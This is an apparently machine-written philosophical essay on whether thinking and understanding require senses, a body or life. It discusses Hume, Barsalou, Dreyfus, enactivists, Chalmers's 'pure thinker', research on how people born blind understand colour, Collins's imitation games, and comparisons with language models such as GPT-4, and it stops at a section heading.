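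Hume's evidence was that every simple idea he could find had a matching impression, and that the impression always came first. For example, we give a child the idea of orange by showing her something orange. He also said that people born blind have no idea of colours, and that nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without tasting it. He challenged anyone who disagreed to name a simple idea that had no matching impression.

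Hume then gave a counterexample to his own claim. A man has seen every shade of blue except one. If he sees the other shades laid out in order, he will notice a gap, and Hume thought the man could also imagine the missing shade. Hume dismissed the case as too unusual to matter, but it suggests that people can sometimes work out what an experience is like from its place among similar ones. The student who has never had a burn may be able to do this, since she has had other pains. A text-only model presumably can't, because it has no similar experiences to start from.

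### Concepts as re-enactment

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave the empiricist theory a modern form in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999). On his account, when you walk round a car, climb in and press the pedal, your attention picks out parts of the experience, such as the shape of a door, the roar of the engine and a mild excitement. Your brain stores a record of each part in the areas that produced it, and links the records together. Later it can partly reactivate them, which is how you can anticipate what the car looks like from behind. Barsalou calls this linked store and its ability to re-enact experiences a simulator, and he holds that a concept *is* a simulator. On this view, you have an adequate concept of a chair if you can simulate the chairs common in your culture and what people do with them. Much of this happens unconsciously, so the theory doesn't require you to notice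 a picture every time you say "chair".

On the rival theory, the brain translates what it perceives into amodal symbols, so its symbol for a chair resembles a chair no more than the word "chair" does. Barsalou objects that nobody has explained how this translation works or found evidence that it happens. If the symbol for dogs gets its meaning from stored memories of dogs, then the memories supply all the meaning and the symbol is unnecessary. He also cites studies showing that damage to visual areas of the brain disrupts people's thinking about birds, which we know mainly by sight, while damage to areas for movement and touch disrupts their thinking about tools.

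Abstract concepts are harder for Barsalou to explain. He suggests that we represent "or" by simulating a scene with a horse, then the same scene with a cow in its place, and attending to the alternation. This is ingenious, but the same alternation could represent a horse leaving and a cow taking its place. To represent "a horse or a cow", the thinker must treat the two pictures as alternatives, which seems to be what the account was supposed to explain.

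The studies of brain damage are fairly good evidence that human concepts of birds and tools rely on sensory and motor areas. They don't show that all concepts do, or that every thinker must work as we do. Barsalou himself thinks that a computer could have its own perceptual symbols if it stored and reactivated the states of its input devices. He denies only that it could have a *human* system of concepts, because a camera and a keyboard are too different from eyes and hands.

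Barsalou later came to think that the senses account for only part of human thought. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* (2020), he criticises researchers, himself included, for studying how people respond to pictures and words while neglecting what they feel, want and do. To understand how someone thinks about eating, we have to consider her pleasure in food, her worries about her health, the people she eats with and what happens to her afterwards, and a camera would give a machine very little of this.

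### Skilled bodies and living bodies

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI programs that stored facts and rules. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, he argued that common sense rests on bodily skill, which no list of facts can replace. Someone carrying a full cup of tea across a crowded room slows down, raises an elbow and turns sideways without consulting a rule. If we wrote rules for this, we would need more rules to say when each one applies. "Keep away from people" doesn't apply when the carrier reaches the person who asked for the tea, so a second rule must say when the first applies, a third when the second does, and so on. In Dreyfus's view, a practised body responds to what matters in the situation without needing these rules.

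Dreyfus also argued that the world contains more detail than symbols can convey. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply with a theorem about signals. If a sound contains no frequency above 20,000 hertz, a recording that takes more than 40,000 samples a second loses nothing. This answers the point about detail well, but not the problem of relevance, because a perfect recording of the crowded room would not show a machine which parts matter.

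Language models are a better reply to the problem of relevance, because they learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. They can usually tell that advice about avoiding people does not apply to the person who wants the tea. Chalmers suggests that training on large amounts of text may give models much of the background that Dreyfus thought they would lack. He also reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt what text-only models have learned to the task of controlling a body. But a model that can explain how to carry the tea cannot yet carry it. If understanding "carry" includes having that skill, the model understands the word only in part.

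Enactivists go further and connect thought with life. Their view grew out of the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living thing as a system that continually produces its own parts, and living as "a process of cognition". A bacterium swims towards sugar, which is food only because some organisms need it. Enactivists think all meaning begins this way. In their view, things matter to a creature because it must act to stay alive, and human thought is an elaborate form of the same activity. A language model does not have to keep itself alive, so they would say nothing matters to it and its words mean nothing to it.

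Ma and Narayanan answer that although every intelligent thing we have known was alive, it doesn't follow that intelligence requires life. They see survival as a difficult, long-term goal in a changing world, and a digital system could have a goal just as difficult. An enactivist will object that a goal set by an engineer isn't the system's own. But we didn't choose hunger either. It evolved, and it is presumably ours partly because we feel it. If so, the enactivist needs to explain whether life matters in itself or because living things have feelings.

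### A thinker that has never sensed

Chalmers argues against all these views at once. His target is what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that nothing can think unless it has, or once had, the capacity to sense:

□∀S∀t [S thinks at t → ∃t′ (t′ ≤ t ∧ S can sense at t′)].

The box means "necessarily", so the thesis covers Martians, angels and machines as well as people, and one possible exception would refute it. Chalmers makes his task harder by defining sensing very broadly. Input from outside, sensory experience, picture-like representation and the body's sense of its own position each count.

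Avicenna's floating man affirms his own existence while receiving no input from his senses, but he is not quite a thinker without senses. He still has eyes and skin, and perhaps he can feel his own body or picture things. Even if his thinking doesn't depend on capacities he isn't using, he might have needed them to become a thinker. Chalmers therefore imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. He accepts that there has probably never been a human one. A baby born without any working senses, including the bodily ones, would very likely never learn to think.

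His example is an artificial system like the one in Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, which starts to think before it has any senses. Suppose that it has no inner voice and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof would do. Take any finite list of primes p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and let

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1.

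If N is one more than the product of all the primes on a finite list, dividing N by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so N must have a prime factor that is not on the list. Therefore no finite list of primes is complete. The proof is not about anything one could see or touch.

Such a thinker seems conceivable. Chalmers relies on the principle that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless we find a defeater, a reason to think appearances have misled us. Before chemistry, people could have imagined water without hydrogen, but if water is H₂O, such water is impossible. Scientists might similarly discover that all thinking involves some hidden state that requires senses. The imagined system would then only be "schminking", Chalmers's word for something that meets our ordinary conditions for thinking but lacks its hidden essence. He doubts that the word "think" works like this,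 and adds that schminking would in many ways be as good as thinking.

Chalmers then considers which theories might provide a defeater. Each has a strong version about all thought and a weak version about some of it, and only a strong version would rule out pure thinkers. Strong concept empiricism says that every concept is partly made of sensory material. He finds this plausible for "red" and much less so for "two". He reports that psychologists now tend to think people use both sensory and amodal representations, and that the evidence favours amodal ones in mathematics. Even if all human concepts were sensory, a different kind of thinker might have non-sensory ones.

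Strong externalism is the view that relations with the environment form part of every thought. Twin Earth supports this for thoughts about water. Burge's arguments show that someone *can* have even the concept "two" by deferring to other people, but not that everyone must have it that way. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark proposed the extended mind thesis, which holds that tools outside the head, such as a notebook, can form part of a person's thinking. They argued for it by comparing such tools with processes inside the head, so they assumed that some thinking goes on without tools.

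Chalmers deals more briefly with the strong embodied and enactive theses, which hold that all thinking involves the body or its movements. He cites reviews of the evidence that favour the weak versions, and remarks that arithmetic may require mental action but hardly requires moving one's limbs. This is a reasonable reply to a theory about movement, but Maturana and Varela's claim was about life, and Chalmers says that he has not addressed arguments that thought requires biology. Their view therefore survives his argument, though they still need to explain why a lifeless system that proved Euclid's theorem would not be thinking about primes.

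### What a pure thinker could grasp

The philosopher Catherine Wilson suggested that a soul without a body would be "almost nothing", since it would have no pain, pleasure, colours or sounds. Chalmers agrees that being such a soul would not be much fun, but thinks it could have a wide range of thoughts. It could think "I think, therefore I am", wonder whether anyone else exists, and suppose that something causes its thoughts. If it could observe its own thinking, it might even develop a small science of thought. But it would know nothing of particular things outside itself, and would have at most an incomplete grasp of sensory words.

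He then adds language. A "pure thinker/talker" receives and produces sentences, but has no other contact with the world. What it gains, in his view, is mostly the ability to think about particular things and to learn facts from other people:

| Concepts | Without language | With language |
|---|---|---|
| Number, logic, "I", "think", "cause", "law" | Available | Available |
| "Obama", "water" | Only through descriptions, such as "whoever has these characteristics" | Available, because other speakers connect the word with the man or the substance |
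| "That person" | Unavailable for anything outside it | Can borrow another speaker's "that person", and can point to words it receives |
| Space | Mathematical structure, but arguably not space as we perceive it | Arguably the same |
| "Red", "painful", "loud" | Partial at best | Fluent use, but still a partial grasp |
| "Walking", "dancing" | Partial at best | Still partial |

The last two rows leave a good deal of empiricism intact. If Chalmers is right, Hume was wrong to think that all thought depends on the senses, but he was still right that we can't form an accurate idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted it.

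### Mary and partial grasp

Chalmers explains partial grasp using Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never seen a colour. From books and a black-and-white screen, she has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains. Most people feel that she learns what red looks like when she leaves the room and sees something red, and Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical. Chalmers's point about concepts requires only the weaker claim that Mary's grasp of "red" was incomplete before she left.

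She still understood a lot about red. She could use the word by deferring to people who see the colour, and she knew how the colours are related, for example that red looks more like orange than like green. The nurse who was born unable to feel pain is in a similar position with "painful". She can say which injuries hurt most, expect a patient to wince when she removes a dressing, and know that he will dread the next time. But she doesn't know what he is dreading in the way he does.

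Chalmers suggests that if Mary were an ideal reasoner, seeing red might not enable her to answer any new question, though she might answer some old ones faster. This is plausible for questions that people can put fully into words, but less so if we show her two unlabelled patches, take away her instruments and ask "Which of these is red?" When she first leaves the room, she might have to work out the answer that other people simply see. A written exam is therefore a poor way to test whether someone fully grasps "red", since it leaves out the questions most likely to reveal the missing experience.

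### From possible thinkers to actual machines

Chalmers wants only to refute the argument that language models lack senses, that thought requires senses, and that language models therefore do not think. If pure thinkers are possible, the second premise is false. As Chalmers himself says, this possibility does not show that any existing machine thinks.

We may also be worse at imagining pure thinkers than we suppose. When we imagine the system proving Euclid's theorem, we may be picturing numerals on a page. Barsalou thinks people do formal reasoning by simulating written symbols they have seen. If he is right, our attempt to imagine thought without imagery might contain imagery we haven't noticed. Chalmers could reply that the proof is valid whatever pictures accompany it. This seems a better reason to think the pictures are inessential than our powers of imagination.

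Some disputes about existing models have little to do with senses. Stoljar and Zhang argue that language models don't think, because they are not rational. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject that argument and propose that if the models think at all, they probably think only by association. In associative thinking, "salt" leads to "pepper" because the two have often gone together, not because one is a reason for the other. Settling this dispute would require finding out why a model moves from one step to the next, which we would not learn by giving it a camera.

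Another doubt concerns how much a pure thinker can understand about the world. Without language, it can suppose that there are quantities x, y and z such that x = y × z. This is true of electricity, where voltage equals current times resistance, and of motion, where force equals mass times acceleration. The formula doesn't determine which of them the thinker has in mind. Max Newman raised a similar problem for Bertrand Russell in 1928, arguing that if we know only the structure of the world, we know little more than how many things it contains. Chalmers's thinker would know more than that, since it also has the concepts of cause and law, and it could add more equations until only one part of physics fitted them all. Even then, it would know how the quantities are related without knowing what they are.

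Language solves much of this problem, because a thinker that can use the word "voltage" can think about voltage. That ability and the equations may be all the understanding an engineer needs from a machine. They would not be enough to establish whether the machine understood what an electric shock feels like.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan take a position between Chalmers and the enactivists, arguing that intelligence requires grounding but not a physical body. They define intelligence as the ability to pursue goals, predict, understand causes and learn from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding but the other three abilities do, because a system that has only learned which symbols follow which has no reason to prefer one outcome to another and cannot find out what its actions cause. A digital environment can provide this grounding. For example, a program can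 learn about a cause by changing a line of code and observing that a website fails.

Ma and Narayanan describe an agent that has to earn money online. It sells small pieces of software, compares what each kind of work brings in and does more of whatever pays best. The example is realistic, but it includes a human partner who transfers money and gets past checks meant to keep bots out. Ma and Narayanan insist that all the ideas must come from the agent, but it still sometimes needs a person to act for it. The example therefore shows more clearly that the body need not be the thinker's own than that the work can be done without a body.

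Their conclusion also depends on their definition, as they acknowledge. They treat feeling and consciousness as features of *human* intelligence, so a machine could have all four abilities and still know no more than the nurse about what pain is like. They concede more about physical intuition, such as a sense of how things fall. They cite systems that learned about gravity from images alone, but allow that a body may be the only practical way to learn such things well. A body would then be an efficient way to acquire this understanding, not part of it, much as catching measles was the usual way to become immune before there was a vaccine.

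### Input and feeling

Barsalou, Hume and the enactivists all include feelings in their theories, but discussions of AI often focus on cameras and robot arms. Chalmers raises a puzzle about what such equipment adds. A multimodal model receives an image as a string of binary numbers, and a text-only model could receive the same information as text, so it is hard to see why only one of them should have sensory experiences and concepts. He considers whether neither model can have them, both can, or only the multimodal model can, because images play a different role in its processing. He leans towards the view that both can, at least when the text is a suitable translation of an image. A first-aid manual is not a translation of that kind, so even on this view, reading about burns in one would not amount to seeing a burn.

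Philosophers have also imagined the opposite case, a being with sensory input but no sensory feeling. Uriah Kriegel's Zoe is a mathematical genius who processes information from her senses but has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotions. She had sensory experiences in the past, so she is not a pure thinker. If she is possible, a mathematician can work without feelings, and sensory input alone would not tell Zoe what her colleague's headache is like. The five people with an inherited inability to feel pain are a real but narrower example, since they have a normal sense of touch.

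In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the computer scientist Kennington (2026) holds that language models can understand language "abstractly" but are at a disadvantage with the deeper meanings of words, mainly because they lack feelings. He points out that babies express emotion before they can speak, and that even words like "democracy" and "career" carry good or bad feelings for most people. Someone who has had cancer, or watched a relative go through it, understands the word as more than a definition. A model can learn from text how people talk about quenching a thirst, but it has never felt the relief.

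Some of what Kennington calls deeper meaning is personal importance. He says that apples mean more to someone who makes a living by growing them, which is true, but the grower and her customers mean the same fruit by "apple". The cancer example is stronger, because the patient has learned what it is like to wait for a scan result, among other things that an oncologist who has never had the illness may not know. But the oncologist understands much about cancer that the patient does not, so it is misleading to call either understanding simply deeper.

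Kennington concludes that learning a language requires a body, because without one we could not feel the emotions that many words convey. Human emotions do involve bodily changes, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. But people who cannot feel pain have bodies, and they still don't feel what "painful" describes. A robot with heat sensors in its fingers would be no closer to fully understanding such words than a text-only model, unless it also felt something when it touched a hot stove.

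## What people who lack an experience understand about it

People born blind, like people who cannot feel pain, lack one kind of experience. Blindness is much more common, so psychologists have been able to test in detail what they understand about colour.

In the seventeenth century, long before anyone ran such tests, the philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a person born blind understand light or colour. He told of a studious blind man who announced that he finally knew what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, describe two of Locke's other examples. In one, a blind person who has learned that marigolds are yellow calls them "yellow" but may think the word describes their texture. In the other, a description can teach a blind man the shape of a statue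 but not its colour, because he knows other shapes by touch and has never experienced any colour.

If understanding colour means knowing what red looks like, Locke was probably right, as Mary's case suggests. But the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found evidence against the bolder claim, suggested by the marigold example, that a blind person might not even know what sort of property colour is. Kelli, a blind four-year-old they studied, knew that physical objects have colours and that only eyes can detect colour.

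### What blind adults know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth, 20 sighted adults in the laboratory and 35 more online. The participants received the names of animals, in Braille or print, and ranked the animals by size and height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

The blind and sighted groups ranked the animals by size in almost the same order on average. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos. But individual blind participants agreed less with the sighted consensus and made fewer fine distinctions. For example, only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows.

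For the sorting task, the researchers counted how many blind and how many sighted people had put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two sets of counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, but the blind participants' piles showed no such pattern.

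Blind and sighted participants agreed most about shape. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, because colour was the easiest property to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Asked whether a wolf, a gorilla or a bear differed most in shape from the other two, 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf, but 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30% said that elephants do, as one might expect of land mammals. More than half said that sharks have scales, as one might expect of fish, while most sighted participants said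 skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

Another explanation, suggested by Locke's statue, is that blind people know about shapes and textures from touch, so they can use what others say about an animal's shape, whereas "white" connects with nothing they have experienced. Kim and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out, but it doesn't explain the mistakes very well. Someone who remembered a good description of an elephant would not give it fur, but someone reasoning from the fact that elephants are mammals might.

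### Why things have the colours they do

Sorting animals by colour tests only whether people know the animals' colours. In 2021, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues ran three experiments that also tested other knowledge of colour, with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*).

In the first experiment, researchers asked blind and sighted participants for the usual colours of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But the groups gave similar answers when asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and were less sure about two books.

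In the second experiment, participants imagined exploring a remote island whose people had unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that supplied power. They guessed whether the next object of the same kind would have the same colour. Both groups again expected the colour to be the same for natural objects and for manufactured objects whose colour served a purpose. The researchers had invented the objects, so participants could not have been repeating facts about them.

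The third experiment asked why things have their colours. About a third of each group said natural objects are just like that, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned a convention and a quarter said the colour makes the object easier to see. Even a wrong answer could come with a sensible explanation. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who said that polar bears are black to absorb heat.

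In a release on the National Eye Institute's website (2021), Bedny presents these results as evidence against the common intuition, going back to Locke, that blind people can learn arbitrary facts about colour but not understand it in depth. The results count heavily against the marigold example. Someone who thought that "yellow" described a texture might still expect two bananas to match, but would hardly say that a stop sign has its colour so that people can see it more easily. These participants were also weakest on the facts, which reverses the usual picture of a person without experience who can recite the facts but not explain them.

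Blind people also know how some colours relate to one another, for example that orange is more like red than like blue. They even share some associations with sighted people that seem to come from looking. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people connect colours with emotions in much the same way as people with full colour vision. This is weaker evidence that language is enough, since red-green colour-blind people see many colours normally.

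None of this affects Locke's narrower claim about knowing what red looks like. In Chalmers's terms, a blind person's grasp of "red" would still be partial, but it would cover most of what people need to talk and reason about red things.

### Differences behind similar answers

Giving the right answer about colour is also different from using colour in one's thinking. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged how similar common objects were. Blind people gave colour less weight than sighted people did, even when they knew the objects' colours.

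Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, looked for differences in a wider range of concepts. They gave 100 nouns, such as "squirrel", "cello" and "velvet", to 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience each thing by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The ratings for sight did not differ reliably, averaging 4.1 among the blind participants and 4.4 among the sighted. But the blind participants rated touch higher, averaging 3.4 against 2.7, and did so for every category of noun except animals.

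The result for sight is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question was how *people* experience each thing. Speed and colleagues chose that wording because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise rate sight at zero. A blind person who rates squirrels highly for sight may simply know that most people see them. The higher ratings for touch are better evidence that personal experience affects concepts, since both groups answered the same question and had presumably heard much the same things about velvet.

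Scientists disagree about what such differences can prove. When sighted people read colour words, brain areas for seeing colour become active, but this might be a side effect of understanding the words rather than part of it. In *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Ostarek and Bottini therefore look to studies that could show causes, such as those of people who were born without a sense or an ability to move, people who lost one later, or people whose senses or movements researchers temporarily disrupt.

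If someone blind from birth understands "peacock", then sight is not necessary for understanding it. But sighted people may still use sight when they think about peacocks, and blind people may use touch or hearing instead. Blind and sighted people's brains also differ in more than whether they receive visual input. Ostarek and Bottini point out that in people born blind, the brain area that normally handles vision responds to language, which may even help them understand complicated sentences.

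In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, Dutriaux and Bottini (2025) used the third method. Their 25 early-blind and 25 sighted participants memorised phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar" with their hands either on the table or behind their backs. Earlier work had shown that keeping the hands behind the back makes phrases about handling things harder to remember, perhaps because it interferes with imagining the action. Dutriaux and Bottini reasoned that blind people often "see" things by handling them, so the posture should also impair their memory for "to see a guitar".

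Both groups remembered phrases about handling things less well with their hands behind their backs. The posture affected memory for phrases about seeing only in blind participants, who remembered them *better* that way. This suggests that "see" works somewhat differently in their memory, but it gives little support to a theory that predicted the opposite. It also doesn't show that blind people understand "see" any less well, because the test measured memory for phrases.

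### Learning a language without its practice

If blind people learn about colour largely from language, other people might also learn from language about activities they have never taken part in. The sociologist Harry Collins came to this idea partly through the years he spent, from the mid-1990s, among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes how he eventually held technical conversations with them, although he was not a physicist. He called this ability interactional expertise, which means being able to talk fluently about a practice without being able to do it. He calls the expertise of people who can do the work contributory expertise.

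In an argument in 2000, Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, told Collins that its four-kilometre detectors only needed to reduce noise to the level that a 40-metre prototype had already reached, because the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the same arrangement for boosting its laser light as the large detectors would. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new arrangement could bring new sources of noise, though he thought they would be a matter of routine engineering. To find a relevant question that Barish's argument left open, Collins needed more than a good memory for physicists' vocabulary.

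Collins also used the idea to answer Dreyfus's claim that computers lack intelligence because they lack bodies. Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Collins agreed that a community of talking lions would have no word that worked like our "chair", because lions do not sit as we do. But he thought that a lion cub that could learn to talk, if brought up by people, would learn to recognise and discuss chairs even though it did not sit as they do. A community's language depends on the bodies and activities of most of its members, but one member can learn it without the usual body. Similarly, a commentator can talk about tennis without having played it, although there would be no such talk if nobody played.

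Collins used the example of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently about a world she had hardly been able to handle. Collins and Evans later proposed the "strong interactional hypothesis", that someone who knows only the language of a practice can in principle be as fluent as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture and say they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people.

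The hypothesis covers understanding a practice but doesn't extend to doing it. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans call the attempt futile. They also think a person who had only the language would gradually lose touch with the practice unless he kept talking to people who do it.

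### The imitation games

Collins and his colleagues tested interactional expertise with a version of Turing's game. It works like this:

1. A judge from a particular group, such as people with normal colour vision, sends typed questions to two hidden people.
2. One of them belongs to the same group and answers honestly. The other does not belong to it but pretends to.
3. The judge compares the answers, asks more questions if necessary (six to eight is typical), and decides who is pretending.
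4. The researchers repeat the game with other people and see how often the judges are right. Guessing would give 50%.

In the early games, colour-blind people posed as people with normal colour vision, and the judges did no better than chance. When people with normal colour vision posed as colour-blind, colour-blind judges could detect them. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, but most people with normal vision have heard little about being colour-blind. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) gives the example of traffic lights. People with normal vision tend to assume that colour-blind people go by the position of the lights. Colour-blind judges know this is wrong, so they can use the mistake to catch pretenders.

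The games with perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, help to show that success depended on having spent time with the other group, whether the pretender had more abilities than that group or fewer. People with perfect pitch are a minority who have always lived among people without it, so they can pretend convincingly to lack it. People without perfect pitch give themselves away when they pretend to have it.

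Blind people were also better at posing as sighted than sighted people were at posing as blind. One judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line. The blind pretender replied that players are rarely in line with it, and that even a line judge couldn't detect a one-millimetre gap. Collins and Evans admit that the test was imperfect, because the blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood. Judges had to ask about adult life to reduce the risk that pretenders would rely on early memories.

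Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade of fieldwork. The test excluded mathematical and personal questions, and the researchers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The result therefore supports the claim that he grasped physicists' talk, but not that he could have done their calculations.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, got a less favourable result with a different design. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a road at a junction, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth and one from the age of three. Then 221 judges considered the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The researchers measured how well judges could tell the difference with

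d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the proportion of genuine descriptions that judges accept as genuine, F is the proportion of false ones they accept, and z converts each proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The percentages in the table show what each score would mean for a judge with no tendency to favour either answer.

| Judges | Detecting sighted people who pose as blind | Detecting blind people who pose as sighted |
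|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (about 68% right) | 0.24 (about 55%, not reliably better than guessing) |
| 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around | 0.68 (about 63%) | 0.40 (about 58%) |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 (about 59%) | 0.67 (about 63%) |

Arsal and colleagues found that sighted judges detected blind people posing as sighted more often than chance, but blind judges did not. The researchers had expected the blind people to pass. The result suggests that the false descriptions lacked something that sighted people notice and blind people do not, as Locke would have predicted. Arsal and colleagues add that a sighted person can get some idea of blindness by closing her eyes, while a person born blind has no similar way to try out seeing.

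But the scores are low, and the test differs from a conversation because the judges could not ask questions. Judges may also have identified some descriptions by their length, since blind people's genuine accounts averaged 338 words and sighted people's imitations only 184. Length would not explain why sighted judges detected blind people pretending to be sighted, since their accounts were about as long as genuine sighted ones. So the results count somewhat against the strong interactional hypothesis, at least for an activity as visual as crossing a road, although the pretenders came fairly close to passing.

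### Whether deep understanding needs practice

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former student of Collins and Evans, and his co-author Francisco Lima reject the idea of interactional expertise more generally. They argue that deep understanding always depends on practice. In their view, someone who only talks to practitioners understands least, someone who also watches them work understands more, and someone who does the work understands most. Ribeiro had studied trainees in the mining industry, who found it helpful to see where they would be working. He and Lima also object that there is not one example of a person who learned a practice's language through talk alone, and Collins himself had visited many gravitational-wave detectors.

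Collins and Evans reply that Ribeiro and Lima confuse an efficient way of learning with a necessary one. Seeing a mine is a good way to learn how miners talk, but longer conversations might have taught the trainees the same thing. They also doubt that Collins's visits taught him much physics, since a visitor to a detector sees mostly concrete covers, steel tubes and screens.

At a small detector in Tokyo, Collins heard that stray light inside the tube could not be causing the unexplained noise, because knocking or shaking the tube did not change the output. He later persuaded LIGO's project manager of this simply by describing the test. He cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, and he argues that it doesn't matter.

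This is a good reply to the claim that one must have done a particular thing to understand it, but both men had shaken other objects and knew what usually happens. Words may have been enough because each man had relevant experience. Collins and Evans come close to conceding the same about Madeleine. Ribeiro and Lima describe her as a daughter and friend who could feel hunger, happiness and affection, and Collins and Evans accept for the sake of argument that she therefore had much more than a minimal body. They reply that she still understood things she could never have done, and must have learned about them from conversation. Even so, her case is evidence about what language can add to a human life, not about what it can do by itself.

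### From blind people to machines

Research on blindness weakens the common argument that a model cannot reason about colour because it has never seen any. If someone who has never seen a colour can explain why stop signs are red and predict the colours of unfamiliar objects, then the model's lack of sight isn't enough to show that it can't reason about colour. Anyone who still makes the argument has to explain why it applies to the model but not to the blind person. Several explanations are possible, because a model differs from a blind person in many ways.

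A blind person can know shapes by touch, as Locke's example of the statue shows, so only some words for appearances describe qualities she has never experienced. For a text-only model, "round", "rough", "loud" and "sweet" are all in the position that "yellow" is in for her. She may also understand colour partly by comparison with her other senses. She knows what loud sounds and warm surfaces are like, so she can think of colour as another quality of that general sort, though Locke's blind man went too far when he concluded that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. A text-only model has no obvious sensory experience to compare colour with.

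Models have read more than people have, which makes their good answers harder to interpret. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, how many colours various manufactured objects would have. Both groups and the model gave higher numbers for objects meant to be colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, than for objects like an instruction manual. Individual blind people's answers correlated with those of a sighted comparison group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. The model's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

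A blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention, a reason that does not depend on having seen anything. GPT-4's explanation used the words of sighted writers. It wrote of instruction manuals that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text, although it had never seen one.

Hauptman and colleagues point out that GPT-4 also gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, arbitrary facts that many blind people do not know. People have limited memories and hear far less language than a model reads, so it makes sense for them to rely on general explanations. A model may be able to remember enough descriptions not to need such explanations. A blind person's prediction of the colour of an imaginary object is fairly good evidence that she is reasoning from an explanation. The same answer from a model is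 weaker evidence until we know that its training text contained nothing very similar.

Collins gave another reason for treating machines differently. He thought computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised, not because they lacked bodies. By socialised he meant becoming a member of a community by talking with its other members. He took that view in the 1990s, when no program could hold a long conversation on an unexpected subject. Today's models do this all the time, and post-training gives them a kind of correction from people. But a blind child also argues, makes friends, gets embarrassed by her mistakes and wants others to understand her. Nobody has shown which of these she needs to learn about colour, so we cannot yet say whether it matters that a model lacks them.

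No one has learned a language without any senses, so researchers can only study people who lack some kinds of experience, such as those who are blind, colour-blind or unable to feel pain. These people still have most other kinds of experience. Studying them shows how far people can extend their understanding from the experiences they do have, but a text-only model may have none to start from.

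## How much of human experience AI models recover

Even if a text-only model has no experience of its own, it learns from what people write about theirs. They write that velvet is soft, that onions make their eyes water and that they felt sick before an exam. To measure how much of this a model picks up, psychologists and AI researchers mostly give it word tasks designed for people and compare its answers with theirs.

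### Rating a word and listing what it brings to mind

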